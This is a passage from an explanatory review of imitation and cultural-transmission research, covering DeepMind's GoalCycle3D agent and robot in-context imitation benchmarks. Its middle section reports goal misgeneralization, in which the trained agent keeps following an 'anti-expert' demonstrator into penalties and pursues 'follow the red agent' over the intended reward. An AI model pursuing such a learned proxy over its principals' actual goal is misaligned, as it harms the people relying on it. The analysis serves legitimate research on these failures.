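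With so few spheres, an agent can find the correct loop by experimenting and lose few points. Four spheres allow only three different loops, and the sphere opposite the starting one determines which loop it is. An agent that reasons perfectly makes at most one wrong guess. It enters a second sphere, and if it loses a point, that sphere is the opposite one. If it earns a point, it tries one of the two remaining spheres, and the reward shows which of them is opposite the starting one.

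An agent trained with a memory but no bot never discovered this. Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that imitation can lead to independent problem-solving. The agent first learns from the bot that loops exist and earn reward, and reinforcement learning then improves on what it learned. The claim is plausible, though the four-phase curve comes from a single representative training run.

In the fourth phase, the agent still infers a hidden goal, but from its own reward, as the RL² agents did, rather than from the expert's behaviour. This is less desirable in an agent that is supposed to take its goal from a principal. It also shows that nothing in the agent's training tied it to the expert, and that it relied on the expert only as long as that was the best way to get points.

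### Keeping the expert useful

Automatic domain randomization, which Akkaya's group developed for a robot hand, normally widens the training conditions when the agent scores well. Bhoopchand and colleagues widen them when cultural transmission (CT) is high, because raw scores would be misleading across worlds of different sizes. The spheres lie further apart in a larger world, so even the expert collects fewer points in the same time. CT accounts for this by dividing by the expert's score.

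The program varies seven features: the size of the world, the densities of low and tall obstacles, the height and spacing of the bumps, the bot's speed and the dropout probability. Every ten minutes, or 30 to 50 episodes, it draws new values for all seven. As with the robot hand, it tests the agent at the edge of a range before moving that edge. If the agent's average CT is above 0.85, the program moves the edge outward by one step, and if it is below 0.75, the program moves the edge back.

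The main training run lasted more than 300 hours, at about 4 million time steps an hour. For roughly the first 100 hours, the agent learned to follow and remember in small, simple worlds. The ranges of the task settings then began to widen. By the time the team picked the agent for testing, the side of the world varied between 20 and 26 metres, and the largest worlds could have up to about 17 tall obstacles, where earlier worlds had none. The dropout probability ranged from 2/1800 to 40/1800, so a stretch with or without the bot lasted 45 to 900 steps on average.

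This method also prevents the fourth phase. In a separate run, the program varied only the size of the world, increasing its side from 16 metres to as much as 37. CT rose to nearly 1 and stayed above 0.7 for the rest of training. According to the preprint, the designers have to maintain an "information asymmetry" between expert and agent, so that learning from the expert is always more rewarding than working alone. The team reports avoiding the fourth phase for expediency, because its aim was to produce strong imitation.

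The agent relies on the demonstrator bot because the tasks are difficult. The designers kept every training world just hard enough for the bot to be the best source of information. If they had stopped widening the ranges while the agent kept improving, the agent would probably have stopped needing the bot, as it did in the small world.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

To find out which components matter, the team removed them one at a time and trained each version ten times, with different random starting weights and different generated tasks. Most of these experiments used five spheres in a nearly empty 20 × 20 metre world. The team measured CT both in training and on hand-picked tasks that the agents had not trained on.

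Three of the weakened agents averaged a score of 0 and a CT of 0. The agent without an expert learned to avoid the spheres. This makes sense because, with five spheres and a direction already set, a random choice among the three unvisited spheres is wrong two times out of three. The agent without a memory couldn't remember a solution and return to it. The agent without the attention loss had a bot to learn from, but treated it as noise and tried to learn as if alone.

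Without dropout, the agent learned to follow, and according to the preprint it collected more points early in training than the full version because it could always rely on the bot. But its CT stayed lower, since it never needed to remember what the bot had shown it. This version closely resembles the method of Ndousse's group, but DeepMind rebuilt it in its own environment, so the comparison does not test the group's original agents.

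The team tested automatic domain randomization separately, in worlds with obstacles. One version of the agent trained from the start in worlds as hard as those the full agent reached at the end, and learned almost nothing. Another trained on a random mixture of worlds from the whole range of difficulty and, according to the preprint, reached only half the CT of the full agent. The results suggest that variety helps, but that the order in which the agent meets it also matters.

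Bhoopchand and colleagues call the five ingredients a minimal set, and the evidence supports that in GoalCycle3D. They don't claim that every task needs all five. In a simpler environment, or with a stronger learning algorithm, the agent might notice the expert without an attention loss. They expect dropout to remain essential, because agents trained without it failed to remember even in a grid world.

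### After the expert leaves

The next test measured how long the agent's memory lasts. It ran for ten stretches of 900 steps, with the expert present only in the first. The world, the spheres and the order stayed the same throughout. The score of the agent trained without dropout fell as soon as the expert left. The full agent kept performing well for several stretches, although its training episodes never lasted longer than two stretches. This was true whether the demonstrations came from the scripted bot or from recordings of a human player.

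The team then tested the agent in worlds and games beyond the training range. The expert was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the next 900, and the researchers divided the agent's total score by the expert's score over its 900 steps. An agent that follows perfectly but then forgets gets 1, and one that follows and remembers perfectly gets 2.

When one feature of the world varied at a time, the agent followed the demonstrator and remembered what it showed across most of the tested range, including values up to 20% outside the training range. Larger worlds were the hardest. A full round takes longer there, so the agent has to remember the start of the loop for more steps. The preprint suggests that a larger memory and more training might help. Unlike the published article, it also reports tests that varied terrain and obstacles together. When both were near the top of the tested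 range, beyond anything in training, the score fell below 1, and the agent could still follow the demonstrator but no longer remember what it had shown.

The agent trained only on games with five spheres. In new games with five spheres, it remembered the order perfectly, however often the path between the spheres crossed itself. It also remembered the order well with four spheres, and with six when the path never crossed itself. With six spheres and many crossings, it followed the bot perfectly but didn't remember the whole loop. Its memory therefore extends a little beyond five spheres, but it did not learn to remember arbitrarily long orders.

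The preprint also includes tests with varied expert bots, which the published article and its supplement omit. The agent coped with bots that moved faster or slower than in training, and with different dropout probabilities. The researchers also added random noise, absent from training, to the bot's movements. The agent could still work out and remember the correct loop until the noise exceeded 30%. At 50% it could still earn points by following the bot, but beyond that the bot's behaviour was too erratic to help.

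This is better than strict Bayesian inference would predict for an agent trained with demonstrators that never erred. One likely explanation is that the agent responds much more to which spheres the bot enters than to each step in between. A bot that moves clumsily between spheres may still enter them in the right order. If so, the test shows that the agent tolerates clumsy movement, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a demonstrator who gets the order wrong.

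### Which way round

Another test comes from a 1965 study in which psychologists gave budgerigars a task with two equally good solutions, showed each bird one of them, and checked whether the birds preferred the solution they had seen. An animal that is only solving the task by itself, perhaps encouraged by company, should be no more likely to choose the demonstrated solution than the other one.

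GoalCycle3D tasks already have two solutions, because the agent earns the same reward for completing a loop in either direction. Bhoopchand and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which the bot demonstrated one direction or the other, and the agent went the bot's way in every loop it completed. An agent that found the loop independently would sometimes have gone the other way. The agent also couldn't solve the task when the bot was absent from the start, but it could complete the task after the bot left if the bot had shown it the route. So the agent learned the route from the demonstrator during the episode.

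The test gives strong evidence that the agent copies the bot, but it can't show that the agent understood the goal. Both directions around a loop earn the same reward, and going back to the previous sphere breaks the sequence and loses a point. An agent that had worked out which loops earn reward would therefore have no reason to turn around, so it would match the bot every time, as would an agent that merely repeated the route.

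### A path or an order

Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't show whether the agent memorizes a geographical path or the order of the spheres. The spheres never move within an episode, so an agent that retraces the bot's path also visits them in the right order. The agent could be storing either "north to the rocks, then left past the tall obstacle" or "red, blue, yellow, green, white".

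The distinction matters because the two memories earn the same reward in training and in all the tests, just as running right and looking for coins did in CoinRun, but they would lead to different behavior if someone moved the spheres. An agent that remembered the path would walk to empty places, while one that remembered the order would look for the red sphere wherever it now was. An agent could plausibly remember the path, since networks apparently memorized routes in the top-down game of Xu and colleagues.

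Bhoopchand and colleagues propose settling this by moving the spheres at the moment the expert leaves while keeping the order the same, but they did not run the experiment. It should be easy to run, since the program already controls where the spheres are, and it would be a good addition to any test of agents that learn by watching.

The team also examined the network's memory, but the results don't settle the question either. They trained a small classifier to detect from the agent's memory whether the expert bot was present, and found a few units that carried most of this information. One changes its activation sharply when the bot appears or disappears. Another unit is active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the bot is there or the sphere is the right one. Bhoopchand and colleagues treat these units as part of the summary that a Bayesian agent would need. But neither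 unit represents the order of the spheres, which is the hidden goal, so an agent that only follows the bot's path could have both.

Even an agent that remembered the order would have inferred the goal only in a narrow sense. Five spheres allow twelve loops, and one full round by a reliable expert shows which one is correct. The agent never has to work out what kind of goal the expert has, because it is always a loop through spheres. The researchers note that GoalCycle3D also makes the problem easier because all the spheres are visible, the order never changes during an episode, the first reward is easy to find, and no mistake is irreversible. The agent also doesn't seem to check what it copied against its reward, since it keeps repeating a wrong order that the bot has shown it.

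*The SocialAI School* (Grgur Kovač and colleagues, 2023) found a similar limit using a collection of simple simulated worlds for studying social skills in artificial agents. Its agents did not learn to imitate in a way that carried over to a new object. DeepMind's agent never had to imitate actions on a new kind of object. It met new arrangements of spheres, but the colours always came from the same set of eight, and the only thing it could do with a sphere was enter it. Its success shows that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to learn a specific route or order from one demonstration and remember it. GoalCycle3D has no tools, so it cannot test the harder question of whether an agent trained this way could work out what an unfamiliar tool was for by watching someone use it.

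## What happens when the demonstrator is wrong

During training, DeepMind's scripted bot varied in speed and was sometimes absent, but it always led the agent to the spheres in the right order. People who demonstrate tasks to robots are less reliable. They forget steps, and some may want something different from what the robot is supposed to do. Shah and colleagues examined what the same agent does when its partner demonstrates the wrong order.

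### The anti-expert

The researchers kept the trained agent's weights fixed and put it in new worlds with obstacles and five spheres. These worlds were 32 metres a side, larger than any in its training. They paired the agent with one of three bots: the usual expert, a bot that behaved randomly, or an anti-expert that always went to an incorrect next sphere. They turned off dropout, so the partner never disappeared, and ran each pairing with 100 random seeds.

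With the anti-expert, the agent followed its partner from one wrong sphere to the next and scored far worse than a random policy. It was still good at avoiding obstacles and keeping up with its partner. Its inputs included its past rewards, which gave it enough information to notice the problem. DeepMind (2022) describes the agent as competently pursuing the goal "follow the red agent" (the partner is red in the videos).

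Following a wrong demonstrator can score much worse than doing nothing. Suppose the right loop is red, blue, yellow, green, white. A bot built to lose a point on every move after the first sphere can take only one route, in either direction: red, yellow, white, blue, green and back to red. If you draw the right loop as a pentagon, this route is the five-pointed star inside it. An expert in a flat world of the same size averaged 23.5 points, which means 23 or 24 correct entries. An agent that followed the star for as many entries would score about −22, while one that stood still would score 0.

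The anti-expert's star-shaped route also looks like a normal demonstration. It visits all five spheres once and returns to the start, like every demonstration in training, so the agent can tell that something is wrong only from the rewards. Shah's group would have wanted the agent to follow the anti-expert to the second sphere, notice the penalty and start exploring for itself.

Many of the group's other examples were built to show goal misgeneralization, but this agent's failure involved "no coaxing at all", according to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, an online post on how the examples came about. That makes it better evidence that the problem can arise in ordinary research, although a single case doesn't show how often it does.

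### Repeating the mistake alone

An agent can keep repeating a demonstrator's mistake after the demonstrator is gone. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* includes a test in which a bot showed a wrong route for the first half of an episode and then disappeared. The agent went on repeating the wrong route by itself and kept losing points, which suggests that the problem was not just difficulty ignoring a partner who is present.

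In another run, the bot walked the right loop for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent followed the bot onto the wrong loop, even though it had earned points on the right one for half an episode and other tests had shown that it could remember such a loop after the bot left. The published plots show a single episode of each kind, so they illustrate the behaviour but don't measure how reliable it is.

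Shah's definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. This agent may not meet that requirement with an anti-expert. It can't solve the task when the bot is absent from the start, so it may follow the anti-expert because it has no better way of finding the order. Even so, it could have avoided further losses by no longer entering spheres, as the version trained without any expert learned to do. The second run, in which the bot changed its route, is clearer evidence of goal misgeneralization because the agent had already seen the right order.

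It's harder to say whether the agent wants to follow the bot, or wants the reward and believes the bot is always right. Both lead to the same behaviour here, and Shah's definition doesn't require choosing between them because it is about which goal the behaviour fits. Either way, the agent had no reason during training to do anything else.

### What a penalty meant in training

The agent sometimes lost points during training because it strayed into the wrong sphere, forgot part of the order or moved before the bot had shown it the way. Since the bot was always right, a penalty meant that the agent had failed to do what the bot did, and the best response was usually to copy the bot more carefully. An agent that learned this would respond to penalties for following an anti-expert by following it even more closely. Nobody has shown that this is what happens inside the network, but it would explain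 why the penalties had so little effect.

In training, the agent never lost a point after copying its partner correctly, so the reward didn't determine what it should do in that situation. Its actual response is a by-product of what it learned for other situations.

An agent of this kind can learn to use its rewards. One version did so in the small world with four spheres, where it ended up working alone. The team did not test it with an anti-expert, but that version might have noticed the wrong order, since it had learned what a penalty implies about the loop.

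### How far to trust a partner

With five spheres there are 12 possible loops, and only one is right. Suppose a partner in training shows the right loop with probability r, and otherwise shows one of the 11 wrong loops at random. Before entering any sphere, an ideal learner should believe the shown loop is right with probability r.

The agent can then test the loop by copying it. The first sphere always earns a point, so that point is no evidence about whether the loop is right. If the shown loop is wrong, the right one is equally likely to be any of the 11 others. Five of these agree with the shown loop on the next move, one agrees on the next two, and none agrees on the next three. Bayes' rule then gives the following.

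| Partners that are right in training (r) | Chance that the first copied move earns a point | Trust after one rewarded move | Trust after two | Trust after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 73% | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| 1 in 12 | 50% | 17% | 50% | 100% |

A single penalty for a correctly copied move reduces the trust to zero in every row, even if nine partners out of ten were reliable. This is because the right loop would have earned a point for that move.

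The last row describes a partner that picks a loop at random, so copying it is no better than guessing. Any better partner is worth trying, as long as the agent learns from the result. After the first penalty, an agent that guesses sensibly will enter at most two more wrong spheres before it knows the loop, so it loses at most three points, whereas an agent that copies blindly keeps losing points until the episode ends.

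An agent may also misread which sphere the bot entered, say on 1% of moves. If r is 90%, a penalty on the first copied move should reduce the agent's trust from 90% to about 14%, and a second penalty should remove nearly all the rest. If r is 100%, the agent attributes every penalty to its own misreading, and its trust stays at 100% no matter how many points it loses, which is how DeepMind's training taught its agent to respond.

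### Training with partners that make mistakes

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training the agent with a variety of partners, including noisy experts and experts whose objectives differ from the agent's. They expect that this would teach the agent selective social learning, which means deciding whom to copy, what to learn from them, and when to explore alone. The preprint presents this as a hypothesis, and the article published in *Nature Communications* in November 2023 repeats it as a proposal. Shah's group also recommend training with varied partners, but they tested more varied training only in games that had no partner to copy. They fixed the problem in CoinRun by varying the coin's position, and in a grid world with monsters by using longer training episodes, so that the agent also experienced the time after the monsters were gone.

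The idea is plausible because it would add the missing situation to training. The results would depend heavily on which mistakes the designers include, because the agent will learn what kinds of mistakes partners make as well as how often they make them.

A noisy expert tries to walk the right loop but sometimes enters the wrong sphere. If its mistakes are random, it will make different ones on each round, so an agent that watches several rounds can work out the right loop by taking the most common moves. A partner with a different goal walks the same wrong loop every time. Watching it for longer makes the agent more certain about what the partner wants, but not about whether to copy the partner. An agent trained only with noisy experts might therefore learn to trust any consistent partner, including the anti-expert.

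Suppose instead that every training partner is either a perfect expert or an anti-expert that walks the star. An ideal learner would now lose only one point with an anti-expert. The right loop is the only one that shares no move with the star, so the agent can find it by never going directly between two spheres that the bot visited in succession. A perfect anti-expert is as informative as a perfect expert once the agent knows which one it has. But this agent would badly misjudge a partner who made a single mistake, because it would conclude that all of the partner's other moves were wrong too.

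The share of unreliable partners also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that training may not remove a proxy if too few levels distinguish it from the intended goal. The penalties in this game help, because an agent that blindly copies an anti-expert scores more than 40 points below one that notices the problem. If 1% of partners were anti-experts, blind copying would lower the average score per episode by about 0.4 points, roughly 2% of a good score. That may still be too little for training to remove the copying, but the designers could easily raise the share of anti-experts.

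Raising the share of mistaken partners too early could backfire. The first thing the agent learned from the bot was to follow it, because following earned rewards. If half of its first partners had led it into penalties, it might have learned to ignore them all, or to avoid the spheres. It would probably be better to begin with reliable partners and add mistaken ones later, much as the training began with small, flat worlds.

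The designers would also need a new way to measure progress. The program that controls the training conditions uses the cultural transmission score, CT, which divides the agent's gain from the bot by the bot's own score. Suppose an anti-expert scores −20, the agent copies and remembers its route perfectly and also scores −20, and the agent scores 0 when alone. The agent's gain is −20, and dividing it by the bot's −20 gives a CT of 1, the highest mark for successful learning. An agent that noticed the mistake and scored 15 would get −0.75. The program would therefore treat copying the mistake as success and make the worlds harder.

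Imperfect partners may become unavoidable in harder tasks. In the preprint, the researchers note that their method needs high-quality partners, and that a scripted expert usually isn't available in more challenging domains. They suggest training in generations, with earlier agents serving as the experts for later ones, and expect each generation to become a little more capable. These partners would make real mistakes, which is useful for teaching later agents to be selective. But a generation that copied blindly would inherit the mistakes and pass them on, so the gradual improvement depends on the agents learning to tell good demonstrations from bad ones.

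### When there is no reward to check

The ideal learner in the calculation learns that its partner is wrong by losing a point. After deployment there may be no points. Without them, the agent's trust in the shown loop stays at r whatever it does, and it will walk a wrong loop as confidently as a right one. Training with mistaken partners would then teach it how often demonstrators are wrong, but not whether its current partner is wrong.

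This method works when the agent receives a reliable reward. Such an agent could find the goal without a demonstrator, but demonstrations still help because checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. With ten spheres there are 181,440 possible loops, and an agent could check a demonstrated one with eight rewarded moves after the first sphere. A partner who is right half the time would save it a great deal of searching. The method doesn't help when the demonstration is supposed to replace the reward, which is the case that matters most for a principal.

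A second demonstrator helps if the two make independent mistakes. Suppose each is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the 11 wrong loops at random. If they show the same loop, the probability that it is right rises from 50% to 92%, since two mistaken demonstrators would rarely choose the same wrong loop. If both are anti-experts when they are wrong, they will walk the same star, so the probability stays at 50% even when they agree.

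Shah and colleagues discuss another approach, in which the system keeps several candidate policies that all did well in training and defers to people when the candidates disagree. One candidate might follow partners and another might go wherever the rewards point. They would behave identically with an expert but differently after an anti-expert's first penalty, which would be a reason to stop. Shah and colleagues warn that the system may be too cautious if it requires unanimous agreement, and that averaging over the candidates makes the result depend heavily on the chosen prior. The approach also doesn't help without a reward, because both candidates would follow the anti-expert if there were no penalty.

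What counts as "wrong" also depends on who sets the goal. In the anti-expert experiment, the reward defines the intended goal and the bot is only a source of information about it, so the agent should stop following the bot when the two conflict. If the demonstrator is the principal, the demonstration is the best evidence of the goal. A person who lays the table in an unusual way may have made a mistake or may like it that way. An agent trained to distrust unusual demonstrations would correct the person in both cases, and one trained to trust them would copy the person in both. To tell a mistake from a preference, the agent needs another source of information, such as a chance to ask.

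People usually can't check a demonstration against a score either, so they rely on other signs of who is worth copying. The preprint mentions prestige bias, the tendency to learn from people to whom others freely defer. It lets a newcomer benefit from other people's experience of a demonstrator without making every mistake personally. DeepMind's agent had nothing comparable. It met one partner at a time and its memory reset each episode, so a partner could not acquire a reputation.

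Human imitation isn't always selective. Developmental psychologists have found that children copy steps that don't affect the result, which great apes don't do, and that children will even abandon a method that worked for them to conform to others. DeepMind's agent similarly followed the bot when the bot switched to a wrong route halfway through the episode. Conforming may make sense for a child, because a step that looks useless may matter for reasons the child doesn't know yet, but the agent had evidence from its reward on every move that the new route was wrong.

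## Demonstrations given as prompts, and whether motion or intent is copied

An agent can also learn to use demonstrations without earning a reward. In supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts a network until its outputs match given examples, and the examples here are recordings of people or robots doing tasks. This suits robotics, because recording someone folding a towel is usually easier than writing a program that scores a folded towel. The training goes as follows:

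1. The program picks a task and two recordings of it, with the objects in different places.
2. The network receives the whole first recording, called the prompt, and the robot's view at one moment of the second.
3. The network predicts the action that the demonstrator took at that moment.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

The researchers then freeze the weights and give the network a recording of a task it has not trained on.

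Training a network with demonstrations as prompts can teach it to understand them, but only if the recordings rule out two shortcuts. If each training scene allows only one sensible task, the network can ignore the prompt and still predict well. If the objects are always in the same places, it can replay the movements in the prompt. Either shortcut may achieve as low a training error as working out what the demonstrator wanted. Similarly, in CoinRun, running right earned as much reward during training as looking for coins.

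*One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan et al., 2017) introduced the method of giving a demonstration as a prompt. After a single demonstration, a simulated robot arm could stack blocks into an arrangement of towers that was absent from its training. The goal in these tasks was always the final arrangement of the blocks, so there was little doubt about what a demonstration meant.

A survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), *In-Context Learning for Robots*, traces the field to two roots, one-shot imitation and meta-reinforcement learning. DeepMind's agent AdA combines the two. It was trained by reinforcement learning on a very large range of simulated three-dimensional games. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer and colleagues prompted AdA by filling its memory with an expert's attempt, recorded from the expert's viewpoint, as if AdA had made the attempt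 itself. This raised its score on some test games but not all. AdA also received rewards and could try each game several times, so a demonstration helped only if it showed something AdA would not soon have discovered alone.

### From a human video to a robot's movements

First-person prompts avoid the problem that a video of a human hand contains no robot commands. This matters in practice because people will usually want to show a robot a task by doing it themselves. *Entangle* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that turns such a video directly into robot actions. The system is a world-action model, a network that predicts both what the robot's camera will see next and the actions that will produce that view.

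The training data contain 21,269 pairs of human and robot recordings from 635 task categories. For about 5,300 of them, people watched a recording of the robot and re-enacted it in the same workspace at the same speed. The other 16,000 human videos are artificial. An image model replaced the robot's arms with human hands in a few frames, a video generator produced the full clip using the robot's recording as a guide, and another model discarded clips whose actions or timing didn't match the robot's. Each moment of a human video therefore corresponds to a known robot action.

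At test time, Entangle receives the current camera image and a 13-frame window of the human video, and predicts the robot's next 24 actions, which take 2.4 seconds. The robot carries out between 6 and 24 of them, depending on how strongly the later ones still rely on the video. It then takes a new camera image, and the video window moves forward.

Xiang and colleagues worried that the network would recognize the task from the scene and do it in its usual way, whatever the video showed. They therefore added a training penalty that pushes each prediction towards the recording paired with the video and away from other recordings of the same task. Without this penalty, the score fell from 62 to 20 out of 100 on a task with a prescribed route around an obstacle, but only from 92 to 89 on arranging blocks.

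Entangle scored an average of 83.5 out of 100 on six real-robot tasks that were absent from training, with ten attempts per task. This is a graded score for reaching the goal by the demonstrated procedure, not a success rate. In RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, Entangle succeeded in 69.5% of attempts at seven tasks after extra training on 43 others, compared with 47.0% for an earlier system called Zero-WAM.

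However, a version of Entangle trained without human videos succeeded in 46.2% of attempts at the same seven tasks. It put bread in a basket 92.7% of the time, slightly more often than the full system, because the objects in the scene make the task obvious. But it stacked three blocks in only 2.3% of attempts, compared with 70.3% for the full system. Success on an unseen task is therefore weak evidence that a robot understood a demonstration unless the same robot fails without one.

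The system in *MIMICDROID* (Shah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) needs no robot recordings for training. Shah, Liu and colleagues recorded people handling kitchen objects as they pleased and estimated their movements with hand-tracking software. A program then searched the recordings for similar stretches, such as moving bread to an oven and later moving a bagel to an oven, and trained a network to predict one from the others. Given one to three videos of a task, a humanoid robot succeeded in 53% of attempts with familiar objects in a familiar setting, 23% with new objects, and 8% when the setting was new as well. Vid2Robot, an earlier system given the same training data, succeeded in 28%, 8% and 0%.

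MimicDroid attempted the wrong task more often than it missed a grasp. In simulation, it trained on taps that turn from left to right and had trouble with new sinks whose taps must be moved upward. According to the paper, it learns "how but not why motions matter", so it can't transfer a demonstration to a different task with the same meaning.

### One set of movements, several goals

Suppose a person picks up a mug, carries it across a table and puts it on a coaster. They may want the mug on the coaster or just want to clear the space where it stood. They may care about keeping the mug upright, or about keeping hot things off the wood. The same movements fit all of these goals, but a robot in another kitchen has to act differently depending on which is right. If the coaster is missing, someone who wanted to clear the space would be happy with the mug on a shelf, but someone protecting the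 table might want a folded cloth under it.

Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from this ambiguity in *ICLR*, short for in-context imitation learning with visual reasoning. They argue that a record of what the robot saw and did leaves out the reasons for its actions, and they add a "visual reasoning trace" to it. The trace is a line through five points on the camera image, showing where the gripper will go from the current moment to the end of the task. The network receives these lines in the prompt and learns to draw its own before it acts.

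Each of the 825 training demonstrations began with a scene that allowed more than one task. This addresses the first shortcut, because the network could not tell from the scene alone which object mattered. The team tested the robot on 12 new tasks, with ten attempts at each. It poked the correct toy in 71.7% of attempts, compared with 48.3% for the same design without traces. In pick-and-place tasks, the scores were 60.0% with traces and 22.5% without. Picking up the right object but not placing it correctly counted as half a success. A version that drew its own traces but received prompts without them scored 51.7% on poking and 40.8% on pick-and-place, so the traces in the prompt help the network interpret the demonstration.

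The simulated tests are harder to interpret because the trained network did better when it skipped drawing its own trace (54.1%) than when it drew one (33.3%). Both beat the design without traces (16.3%). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the simulated training data were too uniform for the network to learn to draw reliable traces.

A trace still describes movement, so it can distinguish goals that lead to different places, such as poking the lion and poking the monkey, but not goals that require the same path, such as putting a mug on a coaster and clearing the space where it stood. In a sample of failed attempts at two tasks, the network's trace also led to the wrong object or container in 40% of the failures at one task and 45% at the other.

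Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, represent the goal separately from the movements. Their system writes it as a short computer program that takes a list of the objects in a scene and returns goals, an order of steps and constraints. In one example, the robot has to put utensils upright in a pot in order of size, and has to infer this from three demonstrations without any description in words. It works as follows:

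1. Software reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and tracks the objects.
2. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, proposes several programs that might explain the demonstrations.
3. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstrator's behaviour would have been if the program described the goal.
4. The vision-language model receives the scores and proposes better programs.
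5. In a new scene, the robot runs the best program, and the planner works out new movements.

The third step applies Bayes' rule with a program in place of the goal g, and assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational both in choosing a plan and in carrying it out. The planner computes what else the person could have done. A detour is evidence for an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available, and a feature of the movement is evidence for a constraint only if it would rarely have occurred without one. Suppose only one in twenty of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keeps it upright throughout. A demonstration with an upright mug is then 20 times as likely from a person who meant to keep it upright as from one who didn't care, and two such demonstrations raise even odds to 400 to 1.

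This depends on the planner's model of how people move. Most people carry even an empty mug upright out of habit, so the true ratio may be close to 1, and a robot whose planner ignores the habit would infer a rule that the person never had. To account for the habit, the planner would need a penalty for tilting mugs, and someone has to think of adding it.

Rational Inverse Reasoning succeeded more often in new scenes than a vision-language model that planned directly from the demonstrations, by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. It also doesn't need a fixed list of goals, since a program can combine conditions that nobody listed in advance, and people can read the program before the robot acts on it. But a goal that its vision-language model never proposes gets zero probability, and the robot could only pick up, move and place things.

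### The Imitator Game

Most of these tests change the scene between the demonstration and the robot's attempt, but they don't measure which changes cause trouble. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, built a benchmark for this purpose. A person demonstrates a task on video, and the robot must do the same task in its own scene, without any label for the goal or any information about how much has changed. There are four levels:

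| Level | Difference from the demonstration | Example: the person steeps a tea bag |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The same tea bag is in the same place |
| L1 | The objects are in different places | The tea bag is in front of the robot, not on its right |
| L2 | An object of the same kind replaces the original | There are loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag |
| L3 | An object of a different kind has to serve the purpose | There is only matcha powder, which needs mixing |

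At L0 a robot can copy the movements exactly. At L1 it must reach the same result by a different path. Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed this test for DeepMind's agent but did not run it. At L3 the result also differs, and the robot shares only the demonstrator's purpose.

For training, the team collected about 11,700 pairs of human and robot recordings in the real world and 10,000 with a simulated robot. They cover more than 50 tasks in homes, shops, restaurants, warehouses, hospitals and laboratories. The researchers trained nine existing models:

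- Four are vision-language-action models, which normally follow written instructions: GR00T-N1.6, RDT-1B, π0.5 and OpenVLA. They received a detailed written description of the video instead of the video itself.
- XSkill and UniSkill learn a shared code for human and robot movements.
- ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT predict actions from camera images. The team gave each a summary of the video from one of three image or video encoders, which made 15 variants in total.

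The team tested the models on five tasks from training and five new ones, at all four levels. All 15 variants ran in simulation, with ten attempts per task and level. Four also ran on a real two-armed robot with five attempts each, and people judged the results from pairs of videos without knowing which model each video showed.

On familiar tasks in simulation, the best variant of ACT succeeded in 81% of attempts, XSkill in 79% and π0.5 in 73%. On new tasks, where the robot had a demonstration but no training on the task (zero-shot performance), no variant did better than 13%. The new tasks, such as placing an object or pouring from a kettle, were mostly simpler than the familiar ones. XSkill did better on the real robot, with 29% as counted by human judges, but the simulation results were scored differently.

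The researchers then updated the models' weights using ten demonstrations of each new task, with the robot's actions included. The table shows success rates on the new tasks in simulation. The last column gives the average for models first trained on 15, 30 or 45 other tasks in the benchmark.

| Model | Video or description only | Ten demonstrations, no earlier training on the benchmark | Ten demonstrations after training on other tasks |
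|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 3% | 21% | 67% |
| XSkill | 10% | 35% | 73% |
| UniSkill | 7% | 27% | 59% |
| ACT (best variant) | 2% | 76% | 84% |
| π0.5 | 9% | 80% | 85% |
| RDT-1B | 7% | 35% | 21% |
| VQ-BeT (best zero-shot variant) | 13% | 35% | 23% |

Earlier training on other tasks helped 12 of the 15 variants, and 14 did better after 45 training tasks than after 15. But this learning happens through changes to the weights. ACT succeeded at the new tasks three times out of four after ten robot demonstrations, so it was capable of the movements, yet it almost never succeeded with the human video alone. To teach this robot a new task, a principal would first have to collect robot recordings of it.

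The comparison between levels uses results from the real robot after this extra training on ten demonstrations. Each percentage in the next table is based on 75 attempts, five at each of five tasks for each of three training set sizes.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
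| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance is stable until L3 and then collapses, and that using a different object for the same purpose is the decisive barrier. The average falls by about a quarter between L2 and L3, but XSkill accounts for about two thirds of that drop. ACT doesn't change, and with 75 attempts the drops for π0.5 and Diffusion Policy are small enough to be chance. These results suggest that the strongest model lost the advantage it had at the easier levels.

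It is also unclear how much of the drop is a failure to infer the goal. Mixing powder is a different physical skill from steeping a tea bag, and a robot could understand the purpose and still spill the powder. The results for π0.5 suggest that the difference in skill matters, because its written description included the purpose of the task and its success rate still fell from 37% to 28%. On the other hand, a model could have learned the substitute action at L3 from the robot demonstrations without inferring anything from the video, because every level received the same amount of training data and each task had only one substitution per level.

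### How general a goal to infer

L3 has another problem that better robots would not solve. The video of someone steeping a tea bag fits "use this tea bag", "make tea" and "make a hot drink", and nothing in it indicates which the person meant. The benchmark counts making matcha as success, so it uses the most general reading. A person who wanted black tea might prefer no drink, or might want the robot to ask, but a robot that stopped to ask would not have completed the task. The designers left out L3 for some laboratory and hospital tasks because a substitution would be hazardous or make no sense. A robot in a real laboratory would have to recognize those cases itself.

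A policy that infers too narrow a goal fails visibly, for example by looking for a tea bag that isn't there, while one that infers too broad a goal may competently do the wrong thing. Success at L3 therefore depends partly on prior knowledge of what people usually want, and a policy learns little of that from training tasks with only one approved substitution each.

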